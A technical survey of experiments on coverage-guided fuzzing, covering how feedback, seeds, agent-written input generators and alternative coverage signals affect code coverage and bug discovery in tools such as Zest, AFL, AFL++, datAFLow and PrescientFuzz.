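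*Semantic Fuzzing with Zest* (2018) compared fuzzing with and without feedback on five Java programs. Zest is a fuzzer that stores the random bytes behind an input generator's choices and mutates them, which changes the choices but keeps the input well formed. It saves a byte sequence if the resulting input runs new code, or if the input is valid and runs code that no earlier valid input had run. The version without feedback gave the same generators fresh random bytes every time, so it lacked storage and mutation as well as coverage feedback.

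Over 20 runs of three hours each, Zest covered significantly more of the code behind the parser than random sampling did in all five programs. It also found all ten bugs that the experiment revealed in that code, each in ten minutes or less on average. Random sampling found eight, some of them rarely. One bug in the build tool Ant appears only when a file contains two particular elements together. Zest found it in every run and random sampling in 10% of them. Zest found another bug in 95% of runs and random sampling in 5%.

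The experiment also included ordinary AFL, which had coverage feedback but no generator. It missed five of the ten bugs, although it started with a valid file and a dictionary of useful words. For these bugs, a generator that knew the format but had no feedback worked better than AFL, and combining the generator with feedback worked best.

*Parser Knows Best (2025)* describes a similar test on five database systems. The fuzzer, ParserFuzz, generates queries from the grammar files used to build each database's parser. When feedback shows that a query ran a new branch, ParserFuzz stores the query's structure for later mutation and raises the priority of the grammar rules that produced it. Without feedback, it generates queries at random from the same grammar.

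In 24-hour experiments, repeated three times, ParserFuzz found 19 bugs with feedback and 6 without. On CockroachDB, it found 6 with feedback and none without. The version with feedback used only slightly more of the grammar, so access to more kinds of syntax probably does not explain the difference. *Parser Knows Best* attributes it to feedback gathering interesting pieces of syntax in the corpus, where later mutations can combine them. The results fit that explanation, but switching off the feedback disabled both the stored queries and the rule priorities, so the experiments do not show how much each contributed.

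A more detailed generator can make feedback unnecessary. Vikram and Padhye (*Fuzzing with Agents?*, 2026) had an AI coding agent read the source code of seven Java targets and write a generator for each. They ran these generators and older human-written ones for three hours with Zest's guidance and three hours with random sampling, and repeated every experiment five times.

For the human-written generators, guidance significantly increased branch coverage on all seven targets, by 40% on average. The gain ranged from 3% on a compiler for a small teaching language to 229% on a BZip2 decompression library. For the agent-written generators, the average change was between −0.1% and 2.0%, depending on how the agent was set up, and was never statistically significant.

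The difference came from how much each generator left for guidance to discover. For the BZip2 library, the human-written generator produced plain random bytes, so guidance had to discover the file header and the compression tables step by step. The agent had read the code and written a generator that produced valid BZip2 files every time.

This explanation does not cover every target. On BCEL, a library for Java bytecode, the agent-written generators reached 54% less coverage than the human-written one, because they assembled files byte by byte and the parser often rejected the results early. That left much coverage for guidance to add, but guidance brought no significant improvement. The reason may be a known weakness of the method, which is that changing a byte that controls an early choice can alter the whole input and destroy the partial success the fuzzer was building on. Vikram and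 Padhye did not test whether this happened on BCEL.

The experiments measured coverage, not bugs, and with five repetitions they could have missed a small benefit from feedback in the fuzzing loop. The agents also used feedback while writing the generators. Each agent could run two-minute fuzzing sessions, look at the statistics and revise its code, and it could read the program when interpreting the results. The fuzzing loop then needed no feedback because the generator already contained much of what the loop would have had to learn. Each generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84 on average.

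*FuzzAgent* (2026) reports a larger benefit from coverage at the design stage, where AI agents write the functions that connect a fuzzer to a software library. The experiment disabled only the component that analyses coverage for the agents. In five 24-hour trials per library, final coverage was clearly higher with the component enabled on 18 of the 20 libraries. Because an agent interprets the feedback, this experiment does not measure the value of AFL's plain loop.

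### Which conditions decide the result

When the seed was poor, such as a text file for GNU patch or an empty file for FFmpeg, the blind fuzzer achieved almost nothing because it had to assemble a complicated input in one step. A valid seed lets blind fuzzing start past the program's initial input checks, and a seed that already exercises the faulty function can remove most of feedback's advantage, as in the firmware tests. But feedback can still help when the seed is valid. Starting from a valid diff, AFL added almost twice as many edges as the blind fuzzer. AFL appeared to do worse than the blind fuzzer on FFmpeg, but the crash counts behind that result may not be comparable.

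Knowledge of the input's structure can replace feedback only to the extent that it covers what the program checks. A grammar ensures that a database query is well formed, but it does not identify the combinations of features that expose a bug. ParserFuzz found about three times as many bugs when it used coverage to search for those combinations. The agent-written generators went beyond a grammar by encoding many of the program's checks. The failure on BCEL adds a second requirement, that small mutations preserve enough of an input for the fuzzer to improve it gradually.

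The best measure of a fault's depth is the number of separate changes needed to reach it from the seed. A fault one deletion away favours simple repetition, and the blind fuzzer found such a fault with 339 inputs. If a fault needs several changes, feedback helps when some of the intermediate inputs run new code. The Ant bug is probably an example, because a file with only one of the two elements may already run code that earlier files did not.

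Collecting feedback slows a fuzzer down, so the benefit has to outweigh the lost time. The ratios for the planted bugs can be read as limits on that slowdown. On the hard JSON version, the guided fuzzer would lose its lead if it ran more than 1.3 times slower than the blind one, whereas on the easy email version it could run 70 times slower and still finish first. Few of these experiments account for the full slowdown. Zalewski matched the number of runs and ignored the time they took. Cesarano and Natella recorded coverage in their blind runs, and so did Vikram and Padhye in their random sampling. A truly blind fuzzer could leave the instrumentation out and run faster, so random sampling would come out ahead wherever guidance adds nothing, as was the case with the agent-written generators.

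## Statistical studies of whether coverage tracks bugs

People run fuzzers to find bugs, but a coverage-guided fuzzer selects inputs by the code they cause to run. Bugs are too rare to guide the search, because a fuzzer may run for days without finding one. New coverage appears often enough to serve as a substitute. To test how good a substitute it is, researchers have measured coverage and bugs in the same runs, and planted bugs in programs to see how many the fuzzers detect.

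### Covering a fault and exposing it

A fuzzer can't find a fault in code it never runs, but running the code is often not enough. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a 16-byte space without checking its length. Every input with a name covers the faulty line, but only names longer than 16 bytes trigger the fault. A 17-byte name overwrites the next byte in memory. If the program never uses that byte again, it ends normally, and a fuzzer that detects only crashes reports nothing.

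To expose a fault, an input must run the faulty code, trigger an error there, and make that error affect something the oracle checks. Coverage records only that the code ran. If the program copies the name with a single call to an uninstrumented library, short and long names can produce identical coverage, so the fuzzer can't tell when it is getting closer to the fault, as in the version of "bad!" with one comparison.

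*Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) separates these conditions in a small experiment on ordinary tests, without a fuzzer. The twelve test inputs executed all ten planted faults, but the tests detected only five. Three of the missed faults computed the same result as the correct code on these inputs. The other two changed the program's internal state but none of the outputs that the tests compared. The program kept a list of past events to discard duplicates, and one of these two faults cut that list to a single entry. The output would have been wrong only if an old event had arrived again after a different one, and no test included that sequence. A stricter oracle could have caught the two faults that changed internal state on the same inputs, but catching the other three required new inputs.

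### Coverage and bugs within a campaign

In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 C programs. They ran each fuzzer on each program 20 times for 23 hours, using about 13 CPU years in total. They chose the programs at random from OSS-Fuzz versions with a history of many bugs, and used AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors. Because crash counts can mislead, they grouped 341,595 bug reports automatically and then by hand, which left 235 distinct bugs. The fuzzers found no bugs in seven of the programs.

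Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. Over the course of a campaign, the Spearman correlation between branches covered and bugs found averaged 0.91 across the 17 programs with bugs, ranging from 0.61 on libgit2 to more than 0.99 on the data library Arrow.

This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Coverage and the bug count can only rise during a campaign, so they would correlate even if only elapsed time connected them.

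A fuzzer reached most of the branches it covered in 23 hours within the first 15 minutes, partly because the seeds already covered them. After that, small gains in coverage accompanied large relative increases in bugs found. Böhme and colleagues point out that a fuzzer might still find new bugs after coverage has stopped rising. They cite an earlier study of random testing by Wei and colleagues, in which more than half of the bugs appeared in the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

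### Ranking fuzzers by coverage and by bugs

To test whether fuzzers that achieve more coverage also find more bugs, Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by average coverage and again by average number of bugs. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.38 after one hour and 0.49 after a day. Agreement did not improve steadily with longer campaigns, and repeating each campaign more than 20 times barely raised it.

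An invented example shows how a strong correlation can coexist with poor agreement between rankings:

| Time | Fuzzer A | Fuzzer B | Fuzzer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,000 branches, 3 bugs | 8,100 branches, 2 bugs | 8,200 branches, 1 bug |
| 6 hours | 9,000 branches, 6 bugs | 9,100 branches, 5 bugs | 9,200 branches, 4 bugs |
| 23 hours | 9,400 branches, 9 bugs | 9,500 branches, 8 bugs | 9,600 branches, 7 bugs |

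For n items without ties, Spearman's correlation is

```
1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))
```

Within each column, coverage and bugs rise together, so their rank correlation is 1. Across all nine cells, the squared rank differences add up to 24, which gives a correlation of 1 − 144/720 = 0.8. But at any given time, the ranking of fuzzers by coverage is the reverse of their ranking by bugs, a correlation of −1. Most of the variation in the table comes from the passage of time, which affects both measures, and comparing fuzzers at the same moment excludes that effect.

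Böhme and colleagues also compared fuzzers in pairs, counting only programs where the two differed significantly in both coverage and bug finding. On average, the fuzzer with better coverage was worse at finding bugs on 11% of these programs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With a much stricter threshold (p ≤ 0.0001) for both differences, disagreement fell to 4%, though only 11 of the 45 pairs had enough data. When only the difference in coverage had to meet that threshold, disagreement was 18%. A clear lead in coverage therefore usually, but not always, comes with a lead in finding bugs.

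### Noise in the bug counts

A low correlation between two rankings may mean that one or both are unreliable. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In Bugs We Trust*, using data from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, on nine of the ten fuzzers in the 2022 study. They also ran eight fuzzers on Magma, a benchmark whose developers put 138 known bugs back into recent versions of programs.

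The researchers split the test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They repeated this for up to 10,000 random splits and averaged the results. Psychologists use the same method to check whether two halves of a questionnaire measure the same thing.

| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
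|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the programs predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, coverage and bug counts predicted it about equally well. With only one program in each group, bug rankings on FuzzBench were almost unrelated (0.07), while coverage rankings still agreed slightly (0.31).

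The likely reason is that bugs are sparse. The 16 FuzzBench targets had 175 known bugs, 49 of them in one library. Finding or missing a single bug can change a fuzzer's rank, whereas coverage is a count over thousands of branches. Madadi and colleagues compare this to ranking students by study time and by exam score. Studying helps, but the score on a short exam also depends on which topics come up.

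The 2022 correlation of 0.49 is therefore weak evidence against coverage, since any measure will agree poorly with a ranking so noisy. It isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table, because it comes from rankings on individual programs rather than from averages over several.

The set of known bugs may also favour some fuzzers. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, give the example of a program that reads JSON data. A fuzzer that produces random input will find crashes in the JSON parser but few in the logic behind it. If most of the known bugs are in the parser, that fuzzer will rank above one that produces valid JSON and reaches the rest of the program, however many times the experiment is repeated.

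Nearly all the fuzzers in these comparisons use coverage to guide their search, so the rankings show how well coverage distinguishes broadly similar tools. We can't tell from them how many bugs the same tools would find without feedback.

### How seeds and programs change the result

A different set-up can change coverage rankings, even though they are stable across halves of one benchmark. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) compared four fuzzers on lcms, a colour-management library. When the fuzzers started from seeds that libFuzzer had generated in earlier campaigns, AFL++ covered the most code and libFuzzer the least, and a random AFL run had an 85% chance of covering more code than a random libFuzzer run. With seeds that AFL had generated, AFL came last and that chance fell below 1%. A fuzzer may do worse on seeds from its own family because they already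 include the inputs it finds easily, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Wolff and colleagues then ran the four fuzzers on 11 programs, with 24 one-day runs for each pairing of fuzzer and program and a different random set of seeds for each repetition. Within a program, the coverage of the starting seeds correlated with the final coverage at 0.78. Program size affected the ranking of the fuzzers. From the smallest program to the largest, AFL++ rose about one place out of four and libFuzzer fell about one.

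These experiments show that a coverage total depends on the seeds and the program as well as the fuzzer, so totals from different set-ups are not comparable. They did not count bugs, so they don't show whether the bug rankings would have changed too. Wolff and colleagues also warn that developers who repeatedly tune a fuzzer against one benchmark may raise its coverage there without improving it elsewhere. *Program Feature-Based Benchmarking for Fuzz Testing*, by Miao, Kummita and colleagues, introduces a benchmark for studying such effects more closely. It generates programs with adjustable features.

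### Planted faults that ran but went undetected

No one knows how many undetected bugs a real program contains, so none of these studies can measure what share of the faults in covered code a fuzzer exposes. Görz and colleagues could because they planted the faults themselves, making 141,278 small changes to six C and C++ programs, one of which they tested through two entry points. Each change introduced one fault, such as a deleted function call, a reversed condition or a signed number treated as unsigned.

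Görz and colleagues first ran each of four fuzzers for 48 hours on the unmodified program to build a corpus. They replayed that corpus on the faulty versions to see which faults it already exposed, then gave the fuzzer another hour to find each remaining fault. To save time, they tested faults in groups when no seed executed more than one fault in the group. They counted a fault as detected only if the fuzzer reported a crashing input, the original program handled that input without an error, and the faulty version ended differently.

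AFL++ detected the most faults:

| Target | Faults planted | Faults run | Faults detected | Share of run faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl (data transfer) | 29,118 | 11,782 | 2,675 | 23% |
| guetzli (JPEG encoder) | 22,961 | 13,249 | 3,583 | 27% |
| re2 (regular expressions) | 21,407 | 11,628 | 4,591 | 39% |
| woff2 (web fonts) | 40,914 | 5,579 | 1,113 | 20% |
| libevent (event notification) | 17,234 | 427 | 81 | 19% |
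| c-ares (DNS), creating queries | 4,822 | 88 | 20 | 23% |
| c-ares (DNS), parsing replies | 4,822 | 941 | 315 | 33% |
| **Total** | **141,278** | **43,694** | **12,378** | **28%** |

AFL++ executed 30.9% of the faults and detected 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of the total. It executed more than 31,000 faults without detecting them and never executed about 97,600 others, so missing coverage accounted for more of the undetected faults than the oracle or the choice of values did. Some of the code it never executed may be impossible to reach through the chosen entry points.

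The other fuzzers' results support using coverage to compare fuzzers. Honggfuzz and libFuzzer each detected about 29% of the faults they ran, almost the same share as AFL++, so the differences between these three fuzzers' totals came mostly from how much code they covered. AFL detected 34%, but it malfunctioned on most of the faulty versions of re2, which distorts its figure.

Inputs that the fuzzers had saved for their coverage exposed 97.5% of the faults that any of the four detected. The fuzzers had generated these inputs on the unmodified programs, so they could not have been reacting to the planted faults. The extra hour of fuzzing added little. When Görz and colleagues gave each fuzzer 24 hours, this time with AddressSanitizer, on each of 690 faults that had been executed but not detected, the fuzzers found only three.

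They also examined 100 of the undetected faults by hand. Eleven did not change the program's behaviour, so no test could have detected them. Five could have caused a crash. The remaining 84 changed what the program did but were unlikely to crash it. For most of these faults, better inputs alone would not have helped, because the fuzzer could not recognise the wrong behaviour. Adding AddressSanitizer raised the share of covered faults that AFL++ detected to only 34.2%.

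The 28% applies to planted faults, not real vulnerabilities. Planted faults are distributed according to where the code can be changed, while programmers' mistakes may cluster. Görz and colleagues checked 100 recent published vulnerabilities and found that 71 could each be reintroduced by one of their types of change, though often only by also breaking some normal function. Many real flaws therefore have a planted counterpart, but the two may not be equally common or equally hard to detect.

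### Faults that do not cause a crash

Other kinds of testing can also run faulty code without detecting the fault. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) planted faults in programs for graphics processors and kept 7,384 that some input could provably expose. The benchmark's official check, which compares outputs within a tolerance, missed 1,248 (17%). It missed 23% of the faults in code that handles the edges of the data, because the official test sizes never caused that code to run. It missed 79% of the faults in numerical precision, because the tolerance allowed the errors. More coverage could help detect the edge faults, but detecting the precision faults requires a stricter check. The overall detection rate of 83% is not comparable with the fuzzers' 28%, because this study excluded faults not shown to be detectable.

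*Metamorphic Testing of Transpilers via Mutation Consistency of Programs* (2026) describes faults in transpilers, which translate source code from one programming language into another. Some planted faults made the transpiler output a wrong translation and exit normally, so watching for crashes could not reveal them.

Many fuzzing set-ups have this limitation. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) examined 1,068 of the functions that connect fuzzers to programs in OSS-Fuzz and found that 63.9% contained no check of their own and relied entirely on crashes to reveal bugs. OSS-Fuzz builds its targets with sanitizers, so those crashes include the errors that sanitizers catch.

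## Experiments that change what the program reports

Edge coverage is one of many kinds of feedback a fuzzer can use. A fuzzer could record less than AFL does, such as whether an edge ran but not how often, or more, such as which function made a call, which values a comparison used, or how much memory the program requested. Several experiments swap one kind of feedback for another to see which details help the search. Extra detail has a drawback, because each added distinction can lead the fuzzer to keep more inputs.

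### Changing AFL one part at a time

Fioraldi and colleagues altered nine parts of AFL, one at a time, and compared each altered version with the original. They ran every version 20 times for 23 hours on 25 FuzzBench programs with known bugs. Four of the nine experiments concern the coverage record or how AFL uses it. The others concern scheduling, mutation and time limits.

The scores below give a version's median result on each program as a percentage of the best version's, averaged over the programs. AFL's score changes between experiments because each experiment compares it with different versions.

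| Change to AFL | Measure | AFL | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record edges without hit counts | Bugs | 74.36 | 88.09 |
| Record edges without hit counts | Coverage, on 22 other programs | 99.63 | 97.99 |
| Keep only inputs that raise a score | Bugs | 83.32 | 70.17 |
| Keep inputs that are new or raise the score | Bugs | 83.32 | 83.08 |
| Give each edge its own place in the map | Bugs | 89.44 | 96.52 |
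| Do not shorten inputs | Bugs | 88.81 | 99.25 |

The first result surprised Fioraldi and colleagues, who had expected hit counts to help. Hit counts had raised coverage in Zalewski's test on GNU patch. In this experiment, AFL found more bugs with hit counts on six programs and more without them on five. The difference was statistically significant on two of the six and four of the five, so the wide gap in the average comes from a few programs, including the PHP interpreter and the image library Grok. Hit counts did slightly better on the second set of programs, but that comparison also used a different measure, so either change could explain the reversal.

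Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that hit counts fill the corpus with inputs that are too similar, so AFL spends mutations on inputs that differ only in how often a loop ran. On other programs, the fuzzer must get a loop count right to go further. They recommend that people who run several fuzzers in parallel leave hit counts off in one.

The next experiment compared novelty search with the older idea of keeping the highest-scoring inputs. The score, taken from the earlier fuzzer VUzzer, rewards inputs that run many different blocks many times. Replacing novelty with this score lowered the bug result from 83.32 to 70.17, and adding the score to novelty made almost no difference. This supports Zalewski's claim that much of AFL's success comes from keeping a varied corpus.

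On four of the 25 programs, however, the version that used only the score found significantly more bugs than AFL. On one of these, PHP, it was the only version to find any bugs. Its corpus never covered more code than the seeds had, so it was in effect a blind fuzzer mutating good seeds. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that the bugs were in code the seeds already reached, behind conditions that take many attempts to satisfy, while the other versions spent their time exploring elsewhere. They did not test this explanation, but it matches Böhme's example of a blind fuzzer that starts one character away from a crash.

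Removing collisions from AFL's coverage map improved results on six programs, significantly on two. Unmodified AFL did better on Wireshark and FFmpeg, although neither difference was significant. Both programs have more edges than the map has entries, so the modified version had collisions too. It numbered edges in order, which concentrated its collisions in one region of the code and hid that region from the fuzzer. Unmodified AFL spread its collisions over the whole program because it assigned identifiers at random.

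The last row of the table shows a drawback of treating coverage as a full description of a run. Before AFL mutates a seed, it tries to cut pieces out of the seed and accepts each cut that leaves the coverage record unchanged. Disabling this step gave the best result on eight programs, and the difference was significant on five of them. AFL may waste time on cuts that fail, especially in complex formats such as PDF, and it may also remove data that affects the program without changing its edge coverage.

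Tools that select seeds before fuzzing have the same weakness. *Peeling Off the Cocoon* (2026) gives an example with three seeds that follow the same path through a program. A tool that compares coverage treats them as duplicates, but one contains "ello", which is needed to pass a later check. An earlier line prevents that value from showing in the coverage, so the tool may discard the most useful seed.

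Most differences in the nine experiments were not statistically significant, even with 20 runs per program. The averages are therefore better evidence that these choices matter on some programs than that one setting is best in general.

### Calling context and other finer coverage

A program may use the same function for all its string comparisons. If one input makes the function check a file header and another makes it check a password, the edges inside the function are the same for both. Recording the calling context distinguishes the two cases by combining each edge with the chain of function calls that led to it.

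Wang, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Be Sensitive and Collaborative*, give a general definition for comparing such signals. Signal A is more sensitive than signal B if two conditions hold:

1. Whenever A gives the same record for two inputs, B does too.
2. For at least one program and one pair of inputs, B gives the same record but A gives different ones.

Edges are more sensitive than blocks by this definition, and edges with calling context are more sensitive than edges alone. Some signals can't be ranked against each other. For example, calling context and memory accesses add different details, so each can distinguish inputs that the other can't.

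Wang and colleagues built six finer signals into AFL. One records calling context, three record sequences of two, four or eight successive edges, and two record which memory addresses the program uses after each edge. They tested these signals on 205 small programs written for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each program has one planted vulnerability. They ran each version of AFL for six hours with two fuzzers in parallel and repeated each test ten times.

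Together, the versions crashed 110 of the programs. The version using edges alone crashed 89, the one that added calling context crashed 96, and the one that added all memory accesses crashed only 77. The calling-context version crashed 13 programs that the edges-only version did not, but it failed to crash six that the edges-only version did.

To check whether the signal itself had made the difference, Wang and colleagues traced each crash back through the seeds that led to it. For nine of the 13 programs, plain edge coverage would have discarded at least one of those seeds. Chance or differences in speed may explain the results for the other four.

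The poor result for memory accesses shows the cost of sensitivity. Wang and colleagues counted the seeds that each signal kept on ordinary programs:

| Program | Edges | With calling context | Sequences of eight edges | With memory accesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objdump | 6,015 | 42,625 | 22,914 | 49,401 |
| tiff2pdf | 834 | 883 | 2,395 | 143,902 |
| gzip | 1,305 | 1,340 | 5,446 | 124,253 |

If a fuzzer divides 100 million runs on tiff2pdf evenly among its seeds, each seed receives about 120,000 mutations when there are 834 seeds, but only about 700 when there are 143,902. A seed one correct mutation away from new code may need thousands of attempts to reach it, so 700 are likely to be too few. Many of the other seeds in the larger set are also near-copies.

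Running fuzzers with different signals side by side removes the need to choose one signal. Wang and colleagues ran 14 fuzzers on each of the competition programs. When all 14 used edges and shared their seeds, they crashed 94 programs. Two fuzzers for each of the seven signals crashed 109, or 110 if they also shared seeds across signals. The number of machines was the same each time, so the gain came from the variety of signals. On the other programs, sharing seeds across signals sometimes did worse than using edges alone, possibly because exchanging so many seeds took too much time.

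*State Space Search in Fuzzing* (Herrera, 2024) later compared 15 versions of AFL++, including a blind one, on 18 FuzzBench programs, with ten runs of 24 hours each. Collision-free edge coverage reached the most edges on more programs than any other version. Calling context brought no meaningful improvement, and coverage fell by 10% on average as edge sequences grew longer. On the database SQLite, the version that recorded memory accesses reached 11,456 edges, compared with 13,259 for the blind version and 24,582 for collision-free edge coverage.

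Counting edges favours the version guided by edge coverage, because it selects inputs that reach new edges. So Herrera also replayed inputs from two versions on the image library libpng and counted edges separately for each calling context. The version guided by context had explored more combinations of edge and context, although the two versions looked identical by the usual count. Herrera did not count bugs in this comparison, so it does not show whether exploring the extra combinations helps find them.

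### Progress through comparisons

Edge coverage gives no partial credit when a program checks for "bad!" in a single comparison. Two kinds of tool address this problem directly.

The first, laf-intel (2016), splits multi-byte comparisons into single-byte ones at compile time, so matching only some of the bytes again produces new coverage. The rewritten program has more edges, so the corpus grows and the coverage map fills up sooner.

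The second kind of tool records the values that the program compares. *PrescientFuzz* (Blackwell and Clark, 2024) describes how the fuzzer REDQUEEN does this with the eight fixed bytes that must begin every PNG file. REDQUEEN detects that the program compares eight bytes of the input with another value, and tries replacing them with that value. In the same way, if the seed is "good" and the program compares it with "bad!", the fuzzer can replace "good" with "bad!" and cause the crash on the next run. This works without any information about what the check is for. The method fails if the program first transforms the bytes in a way that the fuzzer can't reverse, for instance by hashing a password.

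AFL++ includes a version of this method called CmpLog. Herrera tested AFL++ with and without it in five runs of 24 hours. On pcre2test, a program for testing regular expressions, CmpLog raised the share of code covered from 56% to 62%. The gap was much wider when both versions had run 38 million inputs, with 56% covered with CmpLog and 38% without it. In a separate speed test, programs with CmpLog took 2.8 times as long as uninstrumented ones, compared with 1.2 times for edge coverage alone, so slower execution probably cancelled part of the gain per input. On two compilers, CmpLog changed the final coverage by about half a percentage point or less.

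Herrera also ran both versions on Magma's known bugs, counting a bug separately for each program in which a fuzzer triggered it. AFL++ triggered 53 bugs with edges alone and 49 with CmpLog, and the two versions together triggered 60. Within about a minute, CmpLog found one libpng bug that the edge-only version never found, but it took more than twice as long as that version, on average, to find another. Five runs are too few to draw firm conclusions about single bugs, but these results also favour running different signals together.

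### Data flow

Data-flow coverage records where a program creates a piece of data and where it later uses it. Herrera's fuzzer, datAFLow, gives each place that creates a tracked variable a random tag, and does the same for each place that uses one. When the program uses the variable, the inserted code combines the two tags in much the same way as AFL combines two blocks:

```
simple:       index = creation_tag XOR use_tag
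with offset:  index = creation_tag XOR (use_tag + offset)
```

Suppose a program keeps a table of three commands and reads it in two places. The simple version records two possible connections, one for each place. The version with offsets also distinguishes the three entries, which makes six possible connections. An even finer version records the values the program reads. Tracking every variable would be too slow, so datAFLow tracks only arrays, or arrays and structures (groups of related variables).

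Even so, the tracking slows programs down. In the speed test, programs instrumented with datAFLow took between 10.7 and 15 times as long to run as uninstrumented ones. In the fuzzing runs, AFL++ tried an average of 1,172 inputs per second and datAFLow 270. The best version of datAFLow triggered 39 of the Magma bugs, compared with 53 for AFL++ with edges alone. Recording the values read gave the worst results.

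AFL++ also covered more connections between the creation and use of data than datAFLow did, although it was not guided by them. Speed explains most of this gap. When Herrera compared the fuzzers after the same number of inputs, the simple version of datAFLow that tracks arrays and structures came within about 1% of AFL++ on all four programs with usable data. But this also means that data-flow guidance hardly helped datAFLow cover more data flow per input.

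The signal did help with some bugs. One bug in the Lua interpreter occurs when the program fails to update a stored position while tracing a function. No branch indicates this failure, so edge coverage can't guide the fuzzer toward it. All six versions of datAFLow triggered the bug within 13 minutes on average, while AFL++ using only edge coverage took about six hours.

A second Lua bug involves a string that should be exactly "r" or "w". The compiler had turned the check for extra characters into an operation without a branch, so valid and invalid strings could produce the same edges. Only datAFLow triggered the bug, and only in one run of one version, which could have been luck.

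datAFLow also triggered a bug in OpenSSL and another in a PDF tool far sooner than AFL++. Angora did too, and it is guided by edges and calling context and traces how input bytes reach comparisons. Finding these bugs quickly therefore doesn't require guidance by data-flow coverage.

Herrera expected data flow to do better on programs whose branches are a poor guide to their behaviour, but rejected that hypothesis after the experiments. He suggests combining data flow with edge coverage. In his comparison of 15 versions, the one that combined edges with data dependencies covered about as many edges as the best edge-only version on most programs. The version of datAFLow that recorded offsets, without edges, covered fewer edges than the blind fuzzer on 16 of the 18 programs.

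### Program state

Some bugs depend on what a program has done before. Suppose a server crashes only if an UPLOAD command follows a failed LOGIN. If separate inputs have already covered the code for a failed login and for an upload, the sequence that causes the crash may add no new edge coverage.

Server programs usually store their current state in a variable that takes named values such as INIT or READY. In *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing*, Ba, Böhme and colleagues (2022) found such variables in all 50 widely used protocol implementations they examined. Their fuzzer identifies the variables automatically, records the sequence of values they take, and keeps inputs that produce a new sequence. It found bugs that depend on the server's state twice as fast as the fuzzer it was built on. The method doesn't need to interpret names such as READY, but it relies on programmers having named the important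 states.

*Fuzzing in the 2020s* (Fioraldi, 2023) describes InvsCov, a fuzzer whose signal does not require named states. It first learns which values and relationships between variables are usual at each block, for instance that a length is always greater than zero. During fuzzing, it rewards inputs that break one or more of these rules. In one audio-processing function, a bug appears only when an input breaks two rules at once. Edge coverage does not distinguish an input that breaks one of them from one that breaks neither, but InvsCov can keep the first and mutate it further.

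InvsCov ignores most changes in a variable and reacts only when the value becomes unusual, which keeps the number of new distinctions manageable. Fioraldi reports that InvsCov found more bugs than fuzzers guided by code coverage alone, and different ones. They included two vulnerabilities in a library that OSS-Fuzz was already testing daily.

### Time and memory

An attacker can also disable a service by sending an input that takes too long to process or uses too much memory. Edge coverage is a poor guide to such inputs because they may run the same code as harmless ones.

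Insertion sort is a simple example. It sorts a list by moving each number back past any larger ones. A list of 20 numbers in reverse order requires 190 moves, and a list of 200 requires 19,900. AFL puts 190 in its top bucket, for counts of 128 or more. The count of 19,900 overflows the one-byte counter many times and ends at 188, which falls in the same bucket, so AFL treats the two counts as equal.

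*PerfFuzz* (Lemieux, Padhye and colleagues, 2018) keeps an input if it runs any one edge more often than every earlier input did. On four C programs, its inputs ran the busiest branch 5 to 69 times as often as inputs from earlier work that maximised a single total. PerfFuzz also maximises scores, but it keeps a separate record for each edge, so an input that slows the sorting code can stay in the corpus beside one that slows the parser. This preserves the variety that Fioraldi and colleagues' single-score version lacked.

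MemLock, by Wen and colleagues (2020), applies a similar idea to memory. It keeps inputs that increase memory use as well as those that reach new code. In tests on 14 programs, it found more memory-consumption bugs than AFL or PerfFuzz did, and the work led to 15 new entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. MemLock and PerfFuzz each search for a particular kind of failure, so their results are little evidence of whether these signals help to find other bugs.

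### Letting a person or the program's structure choose

Automatic signals add detail everywhere, including where it is useless, but a person who understands the program can add it only where it matters. Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2020) built IJON to let users do this by marking part of the program's state as worth exploring, usually with a single line of code.

*IJON: Exploring Deep State Spaces via Fuzzing* gives the example of a game in which the input moves a player through a maze. The same few branches handle every step, so AFL soon stops seeing new edges and discards most inputs that take the player further. With IJON, a user can tell the fuzzer to treat each new pair of coordinates as new coverage. The fuzzer then keeps an input for every position reached and extends those routes until one leads out. With similar help, the fuzzer completed levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The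 user does not need to know the solution, only that the position matters and that details such as the time on the clock do not.

IJON also solved challenges from the DARPA competition that earlier attempts had not. In these cases, ordinary fuzzing had failed and an expert knew what to mark, so the results show how much one good hint can achieve, but not how often a user will have one.

PrescientFuzz favours seeds whose paths border on code that no input has reached. It finds these seeds using the program's control-flow graph, which a compiler can produce without human help. The graph records which blocks of code can follow which, but not what the blocks do.

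Blackwell and Clark illustrate the method with a program in which five inputs have each reached a different branch. Four of the branches lead nowhere new. The fifth ends at a hard check with six unreached blocks behind it, one immediately after the check and five a step further on. AFL would treat all five inputs as equally useful, since each is needed to cover the branches found so far. PrescientFuzz adds up a score over the unreached blocks:

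```
score of a seed = sum of 1 / (steps to the block × seeds that can reach it)
```

The fifth seed scores 1 + 5 × ½ = 3.5 and the others score zero. Dividing by the number of seeds that can reach a block prevents the fuzzer from spending most of its effort on many similar seeds. PrescientFuzz also divides the score by the seed's running time.

On the 23 programs in FuzzBench's coverage test, PrescientFuzz scored 98.49 after two hours and 99.05 after 23 hours, while the LibAFL fuzzer it was built from scored 96.93 and 97.79. Blackwell and Clark expected the lead to shrink, because the graph helps the fuzzer choose where to work but doesn't help it pass the check once it gets there.

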